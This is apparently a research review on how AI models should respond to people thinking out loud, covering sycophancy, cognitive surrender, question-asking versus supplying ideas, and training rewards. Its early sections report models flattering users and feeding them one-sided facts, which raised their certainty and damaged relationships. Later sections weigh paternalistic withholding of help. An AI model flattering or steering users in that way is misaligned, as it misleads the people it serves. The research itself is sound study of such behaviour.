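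### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic replies made participants more certain they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated those replies higher and trusted the model more.

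One-sided facts may mislead users more than flattering language does. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots about political topics made people's views more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts caused this change, while validation mostly made the conversations more enjoyable. People regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. So an assistant that never says "Great idea!" could still mislead the librarian by listing five true reasons why retired people like libraries and none why they might stay at home.

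A 2026 experiment by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths is closer to developing an idea. They adapted a classic puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind numbers such as 2, 4, 6. Someone who suspects that the numbers go up in twos learns little from seeing 8, 10, 12, because it also fits many other rules, including the original puzzle's answer, any three increasing numbers. In the new version, 557 people got help from AI. An ordinary model hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. When people instead saw random examples that fitted the true rule, they discovered it about five times as often.

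The librarian has a guess about why the reading room is empty, and could hear agreement for half an hour without learning whether the guess is right. No single observation would reveal why the room is empty, but one that would be surprising if the guess were true, such as retired people filling the café next door every morning, would help more than another reason to believe it.

### Accepting answers without checking them

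People also accept answers that don't flatter them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. People consulted it about half the time. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. The table shows Shaw and Nave's overall results.

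| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI's answer as their own judgment with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people stay in charge.

The 79.8% figure makes surrender look more common than it probably was. The chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people without a chatbot also got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who agreed with the chatbot may have thought about the puzzle and made the same mistake. The fairest measure of harm is the drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, which is still large, particularly since it includes people who never opened the chatbot.

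People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither payment nor feedback. Because the researchers combined payment and feedback, it isn't clear which one helped. The librarian has a reason to care about the result but gets no immediate feedback. She or he will need weeks of attendance at the coffee hour to learn anything, and will never learn how the rejected plans would have done.

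### Judgment in real conversations

Sharma's team looked for signs of the same problem in everyday use by having Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

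When users' beliefs were at risk, the usual cause was sycophantic validation, and much less often invention by the assistant. Users often asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back on the answer. In some of the clearest cases of harm, people sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted, then regretted it and no longer recognized the words as their own, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

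The numbers are rough. The researchers could see only what users typed, and someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. They report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, which makes this a lenient test. The difference between topics is more informative than the exact rates. Someone wondering aloud whether to leave a partner gives the same sort of fragments as the librarian, but the answer depends more on their own values, and a confident reply could do far more damage.

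Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risks. Only some users leave ratings, and some may want to defer. But the result matches Cheng's finding that people prefer sycophantic replies, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that their judgment is intact.

### Putting the weaknesses next to the idea

Some designers have tried to protect people's judgment by making an idea's weaknesses harder to overlook. In 2025, Ian Drosos and colleagues tested "provocations," short texts that accompany an AI suggestion, criticize it and propose alternatives. If the AI suggested a coffee hour, the provocation might read, "This assumes that retired people can get here before lunch." In the study, 24 people drew up shortlists with AI help, with or without provocations.

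Drosos and colleagues found that provocations could get people to think critically about the suggestions and their own reasoning. How people responded depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much expertise they had, how responsible they were for the result, and whether they could act on the criticism. Because the study had so few participants, it is better evidence about how to write a provocation than about whether provocations improve decisions.

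Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) went further in *FlexMind* by pairing each weakness with possible remedies. Their tool displays ideas as cards on a canvas. In their example, a designer who wants to clean laundry with less water considers a lemon spray. One button brings up three problems, including that the spray may not remove all the dirt. Another brings up three ways to solve that problem, such as shaking the dirt loose with ultrasound. The designer can add their own problems and solutions at any point.

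Twenty design and engineering professionals spent half an hour on one problem with FlexMind and half an hour on another with ChatGPT, both running the same model. Experts rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and value without knowing which tool had been used. Ideas from the FlexMind sessions averaged 3.18 out of 5, compared with 2.59 for ChatGPT, and 17 of the 20 people did better with FlexMind.

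This is good evidence that the tool improves ideas, but weaker evidence that it restores judgment. People saw about 63 solutions with FlexMind and 18 with ChatGPT, so they had more to choose from, and some of the ideas they submitted came from the tool. They called up trade-offs far more often with FlexMind (5.60 times on average, compared with 0.50), but they added no more of their own (1.50 compared with 1.65).

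People still had to use judgment to decide which problems mattered. But an assistant that supplies the idea, its flaws and the remedies leaves the user little to do except approve. It might do better to ask, "What worries you about the coffee hour?" before listing its own concerns. The librarian may know that the last volunteer scheme collapsed within a month, which the assistant couldn't have put on a card.

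### Early praise and early criticism

According to Yang and colleagues, people overlook flaws in early ideas they are attached to, and they give up on early ideas whose flaws they don't know how to fix. Early praise is likely to encourage the first mistake, and early criticism the second. No experiment seems to have compared praise with criticism on ideas as unfinished as the librarian's.

In a 2004 experiment in the United States and France, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups told to debate and criticize one another's ideas came up with more ideas than groups given the traditional brainstorming rule not to criticize. But those people were talking to equals and had been encouraged to argue. A user who takes an assistant for an expert may drop an idea once the assistant criticizes it.

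A dropped idea is also hard to recover, so an unwarranted objection to an unfinished idea probably does more damage than an unwarranted compliment. If the librarian says "Maybe retired people?" and the assistant replies that few of them would come on weekday mornings, the librarian may drop the idea before getting to the bus timetable and never find out that the objection was wrong. If the assistant calls the idea excellent, the librarian is likely to keep talking about it, and the timetable may still come up.

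Praise can do more harm as a conversation goes on. After ten minutes of encouragement, the librarian may have forgotten the noise and started to plan the opening day. Assistants also tend to agree with people, who rarely complain about it. Over many conversations, praise therefore probably does more damage than criticism, even though a single compliment does less than a single criticism.

An assistant can respond to an unfinished idea without grading it. When the librarian mentions retired people, the assistant can ask whether any of them come in now, since the answer could count for or against the idea. If the assistant sees a serious obstacle, it can state the obstacle as a condition, such as "That would need a bus that arrives before ten," which the librarian can check instead of having to accept a verdict.

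## Choosing between supplying, asking and holding back

People who are thinking out loud rarely say what kind of reply they want, so developers have to decide what an assistant should do when it can't tell.

### The case for waiting or asking first

People who think out loud often want to form their own view, and hearing ideas early can narrow that view by making them fixate on those ideas. An assistant that starts with a question can still offer ideas later, but it can't take back ideas it has already offered. So when it is unclear what the user wants, the assistant should wait or ask first. This argument concerns only the current conversation, so it could hold even if using an assistant never weakened anyone's skills.

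The argument's weakest premise is that people often want to form their own view. Some of Saghi's programmers did, but Copilot gave them a finished solution. Most users of Gradschool.chat, however, treated that assistant as a source of answers. We can't infer from either group how common the wish is among people thinking out loud. People may also want help before they have a settled request. The librarian, for example, may have typed two fragments hoping that someone would help with them.

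There is better evidence that early ideas narrow people's thinking, but narrower thinking doesn't always produce worse results. Readers in Doshi and Hauser's study preferred the stories written with AI ideas, and teams in Huang's study did best when the model's ideas came early. As with offloading, the assistant has less reason to hold back if the librarian just wants to fill the room.

The argument is strongest on why the assistant should ask before offering ideas. Asking first delays the librarian by only a few seconds if they wanted ideas, whereas if they wanted to think and the assistant lists three plans, they can no longer find out what they would have concluded without the list. But questions can steer people too, and an assistant that waits can offer ideas later only if the user is still there.

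When a message is unclear, the assistant should therefore default to sending a brief reply or an open question before its first idea. The argument doesn't support ten minutes of silence, or a series of questions the user must answer before getting any help.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means limiting someone's choices for their own good. An assistant is being paternalistic if it refuses to share ideas because the librarian would benefit from working them out alone, unless the librarian has asked for that kind of help. Waiting because it can't tell whether the librarian wants ideas isn't paternalistic.

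Some users type everything in fragments and just want a list of options. One neutral reply delays them a little and may irritate them, but a second would be obtuse. If they answer the first with "Just give me some options", the assistant should provide them immediately, without remarking on the benefits of thinking for oneself.

Defenders of restraint can add that supplying ideas by default also makes a choice for the user. Once users who wanted to think for themselves have read a list of ideas, they can't go back to thinking without it, whereas anyone who wanted a list can still ask for one. This is a good reply as long as users know the assistant will provide ideas if asked. A person who has never used an assistant might not know this and assume that "Go on" is the best response it can give.

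### A decision rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research treated software's decision about when to take the initiative as a bet on what the user wants. His example was LookOut, a program that read incoming emails in Microsoft Outlook and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted an appointment, or do nothing.

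The same method works for deciding whether to supply ideas. Let p be the probability that the user wants ideas now. The assistant can supply ideas or wait, and the user either wants ideas or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives each an illustrative value.

| | User wants ideas | User doesn't want ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant supplies ideas | +1 | −1.5 |
| Assistant waits | −0.3 | +0.5 |

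The expected value of each action is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

value of supplying = 1 × p − 1.5 × (1 − p) = 2.5p − 1.5

value of waiting = −0.3 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.8p

Supplying ideas and waiting are equally good when 3.3p = 2, so supplying ideas is better only if p is above about 0.61. An assistant that thinks the librarian is only slightly more likely than not to want ideas should still wait.

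Another way to get the threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. If the user doesn't want ideas, supplying them instead of waiting costs 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2.0. If the user does want them, waiting instead of supplying costs 1 − (−0.3) = 1.3. Then:

threshold = cost of speaking too soon / (cost of speaking too soon + cost of waiting too long) = 2.0 / 3.3 ≈ 0.61

If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 0.5, so the dispute about restraint is largely about whether speaking too soon does more damage than waiting too long. Nobody has measured these values, so the rule can't settle the dispute. Someone impressed by the results of Huang's teams, for example, might think an unwanted idea does little harm and change −1.5 to −0.3, which lowers the threshold to 0.38.

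The rule also treats the response to each message as a separate decision, so it doesn't account for the chance that the user's next message will reveal what they want. That chance is an added reason to wait more readily at the start of a conversation, provided the user is likely to keep talking.

### What moves the threshold

Horvitz points out that the values depend on the situation. The threshold rises when someone is concentrating deeply, because an unwanted interruption does more harm then, and falls when someone is in a hurry, because a delay does more harm. The next table applies this to people thinking out loud, changing one value at a time from the starting set.

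| Situation | Value that changes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | None | 0.61 |
| A personal decision, such as whether to leave a partner | Unwanted ideas: −1.5 becomes −4 | 0.78 |
| A meeting in ten minutes | Waiting when the user wants ideas: −0.3 becomes −2 | 0.40 |
| The user knows far more than the assistant about the subject | Wanted ideas: 1 becomes 0.4 | 0.74 |
| The user is a beginner | Wanted ideas: 1 becomes 2 | 0.47 |
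| The user is stuck | Waiting when the user doesn't want ideas: 0.5 becomes −0.5 | 0.43 |

Higher stakes alone don't change the threshold. If a decision is ten times as important and all four values grow tenfold, the threshold is still 0.61. It changes only when the stakes make one mistake worse relative to the other. In a decision about a relationship, the greater danger is usually that a confident suggestion displaces the person's own values, whereas late help is usually the greater danger when a grant application is due at noon. Zhi's ten-minute essays support lowering the threshold when time is short.

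Within one conversation, expertise can be a reason to hold back on one question and to supply ideas on another. With the librarian, the assistant should need a stronger reason to offer explanations of the empty room than to offer ideas about publicity.

Being stuck lowers the threshold because waiting longer produces little, even for someone who would rather work alone. The table shows only the change that comes from the values. A person who has repeated the same reasoning three times is probably also more likely to want ideas, so p rises too.

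### When to ask what the user wants

LookOut's third option was to ask, and in a lecture for designers Mutlu renames the three options act, ask and wait. These are close to supplying, asking and holding back. The important difference is that Horvitz's question is about whether the user wants help at all, as in "Would you like some ideas yet?" Most of the questions in the experiments on ideas instead prompted people to think further about the problem itself, which here would be the reading room.

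According to Horvitz, a question like this is usually worth less than correctly going ahead, but more than going ahead when the user doesn't want it. Suppose it is worth +0.6 if the user wants ideas, since they arrive one message later, and −0.1 if the user doesn't, since it interrupts them briefly. The value of asking is then 0.7p − 0.1, which gives two thresholds instead of one:

- If p is below 0.40, hold back.
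- If p is between 0.40 and 0.78, ask.
- If p is above 0.78, supply ideas.

At p = 0.6, supplying and waiting are both worth almost nothing, while asking is worth 0.32. Asking is most useful when the assistant is least sure, but it annoys the user when the answer is obvious.

Because the middle range is wide, the rule also tolerates more error in estimating p. An assistant that estimates p at 0.5 when the true figure is 0.7 still makes the right choice, and an estimate slightly outside the range leads at most to a needless or missing question.

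When a system is unsure, Horvitz also recommends doing less, but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An assistant unsure whether the librarian wants a plan could similarly mention that travel might matter and leave out the schedule, the budget and the poster.

### Cues to what the user wants

The rule is only as good as the estimate of p. Explicit wording is the clearest cue. "Any ideas?" means p is close to 1, and "Don't solve it yet" means it is close to 0. Even these cues become outdated, because a librarian who opened with "I'm thinking out loud" may have stopped within ten minutes without saying so.

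A cue is informative only if users who want ideas give it more or less often than users who don't. Suppose half of the users who send messages like the librarian's want ideas, so the odds are 1 to 1. If users who don't want ideas are four times as likely to write "I'm thinking out loud", the phrase lowers the odds to 1 to 4, and p is 0.2.

Hedges such as "maybe" and "or it's something" are probably much weaker evidence. They show that a thought is unfinished, but not whether the user wants help finishing it. Some people also hedge out of politeness, as in "Maybe you could suggest something?" If users who want help and users who don't hedge equally often, a hedge doesn't change p.

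Pauses are also ambiguous, because the user may still be thinking or reading. LookOut waited longer for an answer if it detected "hmmm" or "uh", because these sounds suggested the user was thinking. Horvitz found that people wanted help later when emails were longer, up to a point, presumably because they were still reading. So a silence just after the assistant has sent three paragraphs is weak evidence that the librarian is stuck. In a typed conversation, a four-minute gap may just mean that the librarian is helping a visitor at the desk.

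The kind of help a user welcomes depends on the stage of the work. A user who lists possibilities is still exploring, but once they mention dates, costs or volunteers, they have probably begun to choose. Huang's results suggest that new ideas become riskier at that point, while information about obstacles becomes more useful.

If the assistant can remember earlier conversations, it can use the user's past preferences as a starting estimate of what they want. A librarian who always asks for a list probably wants one now. But last week's request for ten newsletter titles is weak evidence of what the librarian wants when worrying about an empty room today, so the assistant should give more weight to the current message.

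Little evidence shows how accurately an assistant could combine these cues. Horvitz trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, but gives no figure for its accuracy. LookOut also had an easier job than a chat assistant would, because it could learn from whether people went on to open their calendars. If a chat assistant supplies an idea and the librarian takes it up, that doesn't prove the librarian had wanted one.

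### Published guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should make choices like this, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Someone thinking out loud has given hardly any instructions, so the new guidance matters more to them than to someone who asks for a flyer.

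Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency, one of the Spec's five values, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also adds guidance on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people prefer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) summarizes that guidance as using a person's history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request.

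Mowshowitz also quotes a passage from OpenAI that is closely related to the problem of restraint. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, the model can mention that the user might later regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism.

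*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) says that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it. This changes if the person has said that they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in their interest.

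The constitution also warns against excessive restraint. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", avoid assuming too much about what people really want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

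Both companies would have the assistant give ideas to a librarian who clearly asks for them, but their emphasis differs when it is unclear whether the librarian wants any. OpenAI's emphasis on strengthening people's ability to act for themselves could justify holding back even from someone who has shown no interest in improving. Anthropic's test supports this less, because it depends on what the particular person would endorse on reflection. But the assistant has to apply that test before the person has reflected, so it must predict what they would endorse, and OpenAI warns against treating that kind of prediction as a decision. Telling the librarian that ideas are available, and letting them decide, would satisfy both documents.

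Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its added examples have overdetermined answers. When every consideration favors the same answer, an example doesn't teach the model or the reader what to do in a difficult case. The angry email is an easy case too, since few people would object to an assistant asking, "Do you want to sleep on it?"

Users sometimes ask for an answer while doubting that they should. Suppose a librarian writes, "I should probably work this out myself, but I'm tired. What would you do?" The assistant should probably answer, because the librarian is an adult who has weighed that doubt and asked anyway. Now suppose a trainee who asked for coaching last week sends the same message. Because of that earlier agreement, the assistant could instead reply, "Do you want my answer today, or a hint?"

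The models don't always behave as the documents intend. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so a company could use the same model to build a brainstorming product that constantly supplies ideas.

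### Letting the user choose

An assistant that lets people set its behaviour has to guess less about what they want. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. This also addresses much of the objection that the assistant is paternalistic, because the user decides how bad an unwanted idea is. Few people would want to enter numbers such as −1.5, but they could choose between "suggest freely" and "let me go first".

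Commercial assistants already offer something similar for students. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025, initially for universities. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT that July, and Google added guided learning to Gemini in August. These modes guide students with questions and smaller steps instead of answering right away. They suit the trainee better than the librarian, who may want time to think but not a lesson.

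A mode for thinking out loud could instead separate exploring from choosing. In *Scaffolding Creativity*, Rosenbaum, David and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this by giving 105 students 20 minutes to work out how libraries could attract more young adults. The chat window had two buttons, "Taylor" and "Alex". For 73 students, Taylor encouraged divergent thinking and Alex convergent thinking, and they could switch whenever they liked. For the other 32, both buttons led to the same ordinary ChatGPT model. The researchers didn't tell any of the students what the difference was.

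The analysis covered 101 of the conversations. Students with separate modes had ideas that differed more from those of others in their group, with an average distance of 0.34 compared with 0.28. They didn't have more ideas (8.6 compared with 9.2), and each student's own ideas were no more varied. They also agreed less that the solution had come from them, averaging 3.56 out of 5 compared with 4.07 (a standardized difference of about 0.5).

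Rosenbaum and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the design encourages ownership. Their main evidence is a weak correlation within the two-mode group, where students who preferred Alex felt somewhat more ownership, but the direct comparison between the groups suggests the opposite. It is also hard to attribute the added originality to the modes alone, because Taylor ran at a higher temperature than Alex and the researchers used a model to extract the ideas from the conversations. No human judges rated how good the ideas were.

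The researchers suggest that an assistant could choose a mode based on the user's personality. More conscientious students sent more messages to Alex, but conscientiousness accounted for only about 9% of the variation (a correlation of 0.30). A visible label such as "explore" or "decide" would be simpler than a personality test, and would let users correct the assistant's wrong guesses.

People must remember to switch modes, often halfway through a thought. The assistant can avoid this by asking, "Do you want ideas yet, or are you still working it out?" Asking at every message would soon become tiresome, so the assistant should ask once and keep to the answer until something changes. Some users will say yes only because ideas are on offer, but that is still their choice, and it is better evidence of what they want than a "maybe".

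### The librarian's conversation

The librarian's first message begins "I'm thinking out loud" and mentions the empty mornings, retired people and the noise. The assistant puts p at 0.2, so supplying ideas is worth −1.0, asking what the librarian wants is worth 0.04, and holding back is worth 0.34. The assistant therefore holds back and replies, "Empty on weekday mornings. Retired people, maybe, or the noise."

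The librarian adds that the room used to be busier, and that last winter a man came in every day to do the crossword. Then they write, "I don't know." They still haven't asked for ideas, but another bare acknowledgement might end the conversation. The assistant asks, "What has changed since last winter?" The question introduces almost none of the assistant's own ideas, and only the librarian can answer it.

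The librarian remembers that the bus timetable changed in the spring and pastes in the new one, which has the first number 12 arriving at 10:40. The librarian then writes, "So maybe they can't get here. But what would they even come for?" The question could be a request or the start of another thought. The assistant puts p at 0.6 and asks, "Do you want some ideas for that, or are you still working it out?"

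"Go on, a few," the librarian replies. Now p is close to 1, and asking the librarian for more of their own thoughts would be irritating. The assistant offers three possibilities: a crossword table that opens at eleven, a morning for sorting old photographs of the town, and a call to the man from last winter to ask why he stopped coming. The call would help test the bus theory, which nobody has checked. The assistant says these are its own suggestions and doesn't rank them.

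The librarian likes the crossword table and starts to work out who could run it. They have begun to choose, so the assistant stops suggesting new events, but it mentions that visitor counts from before and after the timetable change would show whether the bus is likely to be the cause of the empty mornings. If the mornings were already empty in February, opening the table at eleven may not help, and the librarian will want to know that before asking anyone to volunteer.

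If the first message had ended with "and I have to present something in ten minutes", the assistant should have offered two or three ideas in its first reply, with a line asking what the librarian already knew about the mornings. The deadline makes it more likely that the librarian wants ideas, and the assistant should need less evidence of that before supplying them.

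## Training an assistant to protect the user's thinking

The usual training pushes models towards replying with the list of plans rather than asking "What has changed since last winter?" Researchers have tried several ways of changing what training rewards, most of which make models ask more questions. Hardly any would reward a model for leaving the user alone to think.

### Why ratings of single replies favour a full answer

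Suppose a developer trains a model on human preferences, and a rater compares two replies to the librarian's first message. In one, the assistant lists a coffee hour, a language class and felt chair pads, and in the other it asks, "What have you noticed on those mornings?"

1. The rater can judge the list at once, because the plans are there to read. The question is only as good as the librarian's answer, which doesn't exist yet.
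2. The rater picks the list, and training makes lists more likely after messages like this one and questions less likely.
3. Three messages later, the question might have led the librarian to remember the bus timetable. The rater has already chosen by then, so that benefit never enters the data.

"Go on" would do even worse, since it gives the rater almost nothing to judge. None of this requires raters to dislike questions.

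Models tend to guess what an ambiguous request means. If someone asks about "football", a model usually picks one sport and answers. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this happens because raters may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much to a question that delays the answer.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared how models and people use grounding acts, such as clarifying questions, which speakers use to check that they understand each other. Training a model to imitate good replies had no detectable effect on how well its use of these acts matched people's, but training it on preferences made the match steadily worse (an average correlation of −0.79 with the number of training steps).

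*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with one example. A user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code but wrongly assumes that the user wants common words removed. The other asks what the user needs. A model that rated the helpfulness of each reply alone scored the code higher. When the researchers simulated the next few turns and scored the whole conversation, the question scored much higher.

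### A weight at which the better reply changes

A developer could correct the bias by also scoring what the user can do later without the assistant. In a hypothetical example, a trainee librarian gets one of two replies, each with two scores out of 10.

| Reply | Immediate rating | Later unaided performance |
|---|---|---|
| List of plans | 8 | 4 |
| Question | 6 | 7 |

Let w be the weight on later performance, from 0 to 1:

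total = (1 − w) × immediate rating + w × later performance

The list scores 8 − 4w and the question scores 6 + w, so they tie when 5w = 2. Training favours the list if w is below 0.4 and the question if it is above. Ordinary preference training sets w to 0. More generally:

switching weight = rating gap / (rating gap + later gap) = 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4

The switching weight depends on the user. Someone with a meeting in ten minutes might rate the question 3, which widens the rating gap to 5 and raises the switching weight to about 0.63. With w at 0.5, a well-trained model would ask the trainee a question and give the person in a hurry a list, if it could tell the two users apart.

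It also depends on evidence that is limited for ideas. If seeing the assistant's ideas doesn't harm what people can do later, as in the experiment where people listed uses for objects, the later gap is zero and the list scores higher whenever the weight on later performance is below 1.

The larger obstacle is collecting the data on later performance for the table's second column. A rating takes seconds, but testing later performance requires bringing the trainee back to work on a new problem without an assistant. Researchers have therefore mostly used simulated people or rewarded something easier to measure.

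### Simulating the answer to a question

Zhang, Knox and Choi judge a model's reply by looking one exchange ahead. They start with factual questions that several people had interpreted differently, so each question has several correct answers. For each answer, they simulate a user who wants it. If the model asks a clarifying question, a second model replies as each user would, and the first model then answers each of them. The preferred reply is the one that leads the most users to the answer they wanted. In a tie, the direct answer is preferred, to discourage needless questions.

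They tested the method on three small open models. The table gives Llama 3's F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of wanted answers the model found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 24.8 |
| Imitate examples of clarifying questions | 31.5 |
| Imitation, then preferences from a model of single-reply ratings | 30.9 |
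| Imitation, then preferences from simulated outcomes | 36.5 |

The single-reply ratings did not improve this model's questions, though they helped somewhat with an older model. Simulated outcomes helped with all three models, which is good evidence for judging a question by what follows it.

However, all the models in the table except the first asked a question every time. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 to choose between asking and answering, it asked a question in 57% of cases and its score fell to 29.1. Learning when to ask was harder than learning what to ask. The version based on Llama 2 matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

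The method also requires knowing what the user wanted. Someone who asks who won a football final knows which sport they mean, but the librarian has no comparable intention for the model to infer.

### Rewards that look several turns ahead

CollabLLM extends the same idea to longer conversations. To score a possible reply, the researchers have a simulated user continue the conversation from it, then repeat this to get several possible continuations:

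reward for a reply = average over the continuations of (task success + interactivity − length penalty)

Task success is measured by how closely the final document matches a real article set as the simulated user's goal, or, for code, by whether the program passes its tests. Another model scores interactivity, or how well the assistant engages with the user. The length penalty discourages long replies. In training, the researchers looked two turns ahead and sampled three continuations, which gave better results than scoring the reply alone.

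The initial training used 500 simulated conversations for each of the three tasks (writing, code and mathematics). At every turn, the researchers compared several replies and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest reward. They then trained some versions further on new simulated conversations. The best version for mathematics solved 16.5% of the problems, compared with 11.0% for the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 12.5% for the same model when prompted to be proactive.

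Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of these three assistants. CollabLLM users were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and took 10.4% less time. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". So people can prefer an assistant that asks questions when they rate a whole conversation they took part in, even if raters of single replies would pick the full answer.

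The reward still doesn't protect the user's thinking, because it favors getting the user to a finished document quickly. An assistant that guessed the whole document from the first message would score highest. Questions help only because the assistant can't yet guess what the user wants, so as models get better at predicting this, the reward should lead them to ask less.

More recently, researchers have tried to give credit to individual turns. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a mathematics tutoring conversation in which the method consistently gave the highest reward to the first reply, which cleared up an ambiguity. This single case fits the argument for asking before offering an idea.

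### Users who haven't decided what they want

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) comes closest to training an assistant to help users who are thinking out loud. It points out that asking "What kind of tone do you want?" fails when the user doesn't know. In its example, someone writing an essay realizes only after seeing several drafts that they want the essay to be personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

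Their simulated users have a tree of preferences that runs from vague to specific. For a poem, "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then "includes a cat". At first the user is aware only of the vaguest preferences and can't mention the others. If the assistant asks directly about the next preference or shows something that satisfies it, the user discovers it. Options that come close can also help, since people sometimes work out what they want by seeing something that isn't quite right. The assistant earns one point for each preference the user discovers and loses up to one point for a long reply.

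The researchers built the trees by working backwards from finished stories, articles and drawings. A model listed everything specific about each one and then made the list gradually more general. The trained assistants helped simulated users discover about 10% more than the best alternatives did, in conversations about a third shorter. CollabLLM did worse in the simulations because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the users couldn't yet answer. In a study with 75 people, writers were more satisfied and finished sooner with the trained assistants.

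This shows that asking is not always safer than supplying. But the simulated users never discover anything on their own, whereas a real librarian who hears "Go on" may remember the man who came in to do the crossword. When the assistant says "Go on" to a simulated user, the user's preferences don't change and the assistant gets no reward, so training with this reward would eliminate holding back.

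The reward also assumes that users have their preferences before the conversation starts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may form their preferences during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over what they come to want. A simulated user rejects a coffee hour that isn't in its tree, but the librarian has no tree to check and may accept the coffee hour because it was the first plan that sounded right.

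### Tutors that lose points for giving the answer

Tutoring researchers have tried to reward what a student can do. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had a 7-billion-parameter tutor teach a simulated student, itself a language model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. The method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward for a conversation was:

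reward = student's solve rate afterwards − λ, if a judge rejects the tutoring

The judges were other models, which rejected conversations if the tutor gave away the solution or was otherwise unhelpful as a teacher. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained separate tutors with different values of λ, which sets the penalty. The table shows their results on 500 new problems.

| Penalty (λ) | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
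|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

This is a real counterpart to the switching weight. The first tutor's students have a solve rate 15 percentage points higher than the last tutor's, but the first tutor also gives away solutions in a share of conversations that is 84 points higher. If giving away solutions were the only reason for rejection, the last tutor would earn a higher reward at any penalty above about 0.18 (15 / 84). Even with a penalty of 0.5, the tutor gave away a quarter of the solutions.

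The solve rates also make telling the student the answer look more effective than it is. The simulated student took its final test on the same problem, with the conversation still in view, so it could copy the answer.

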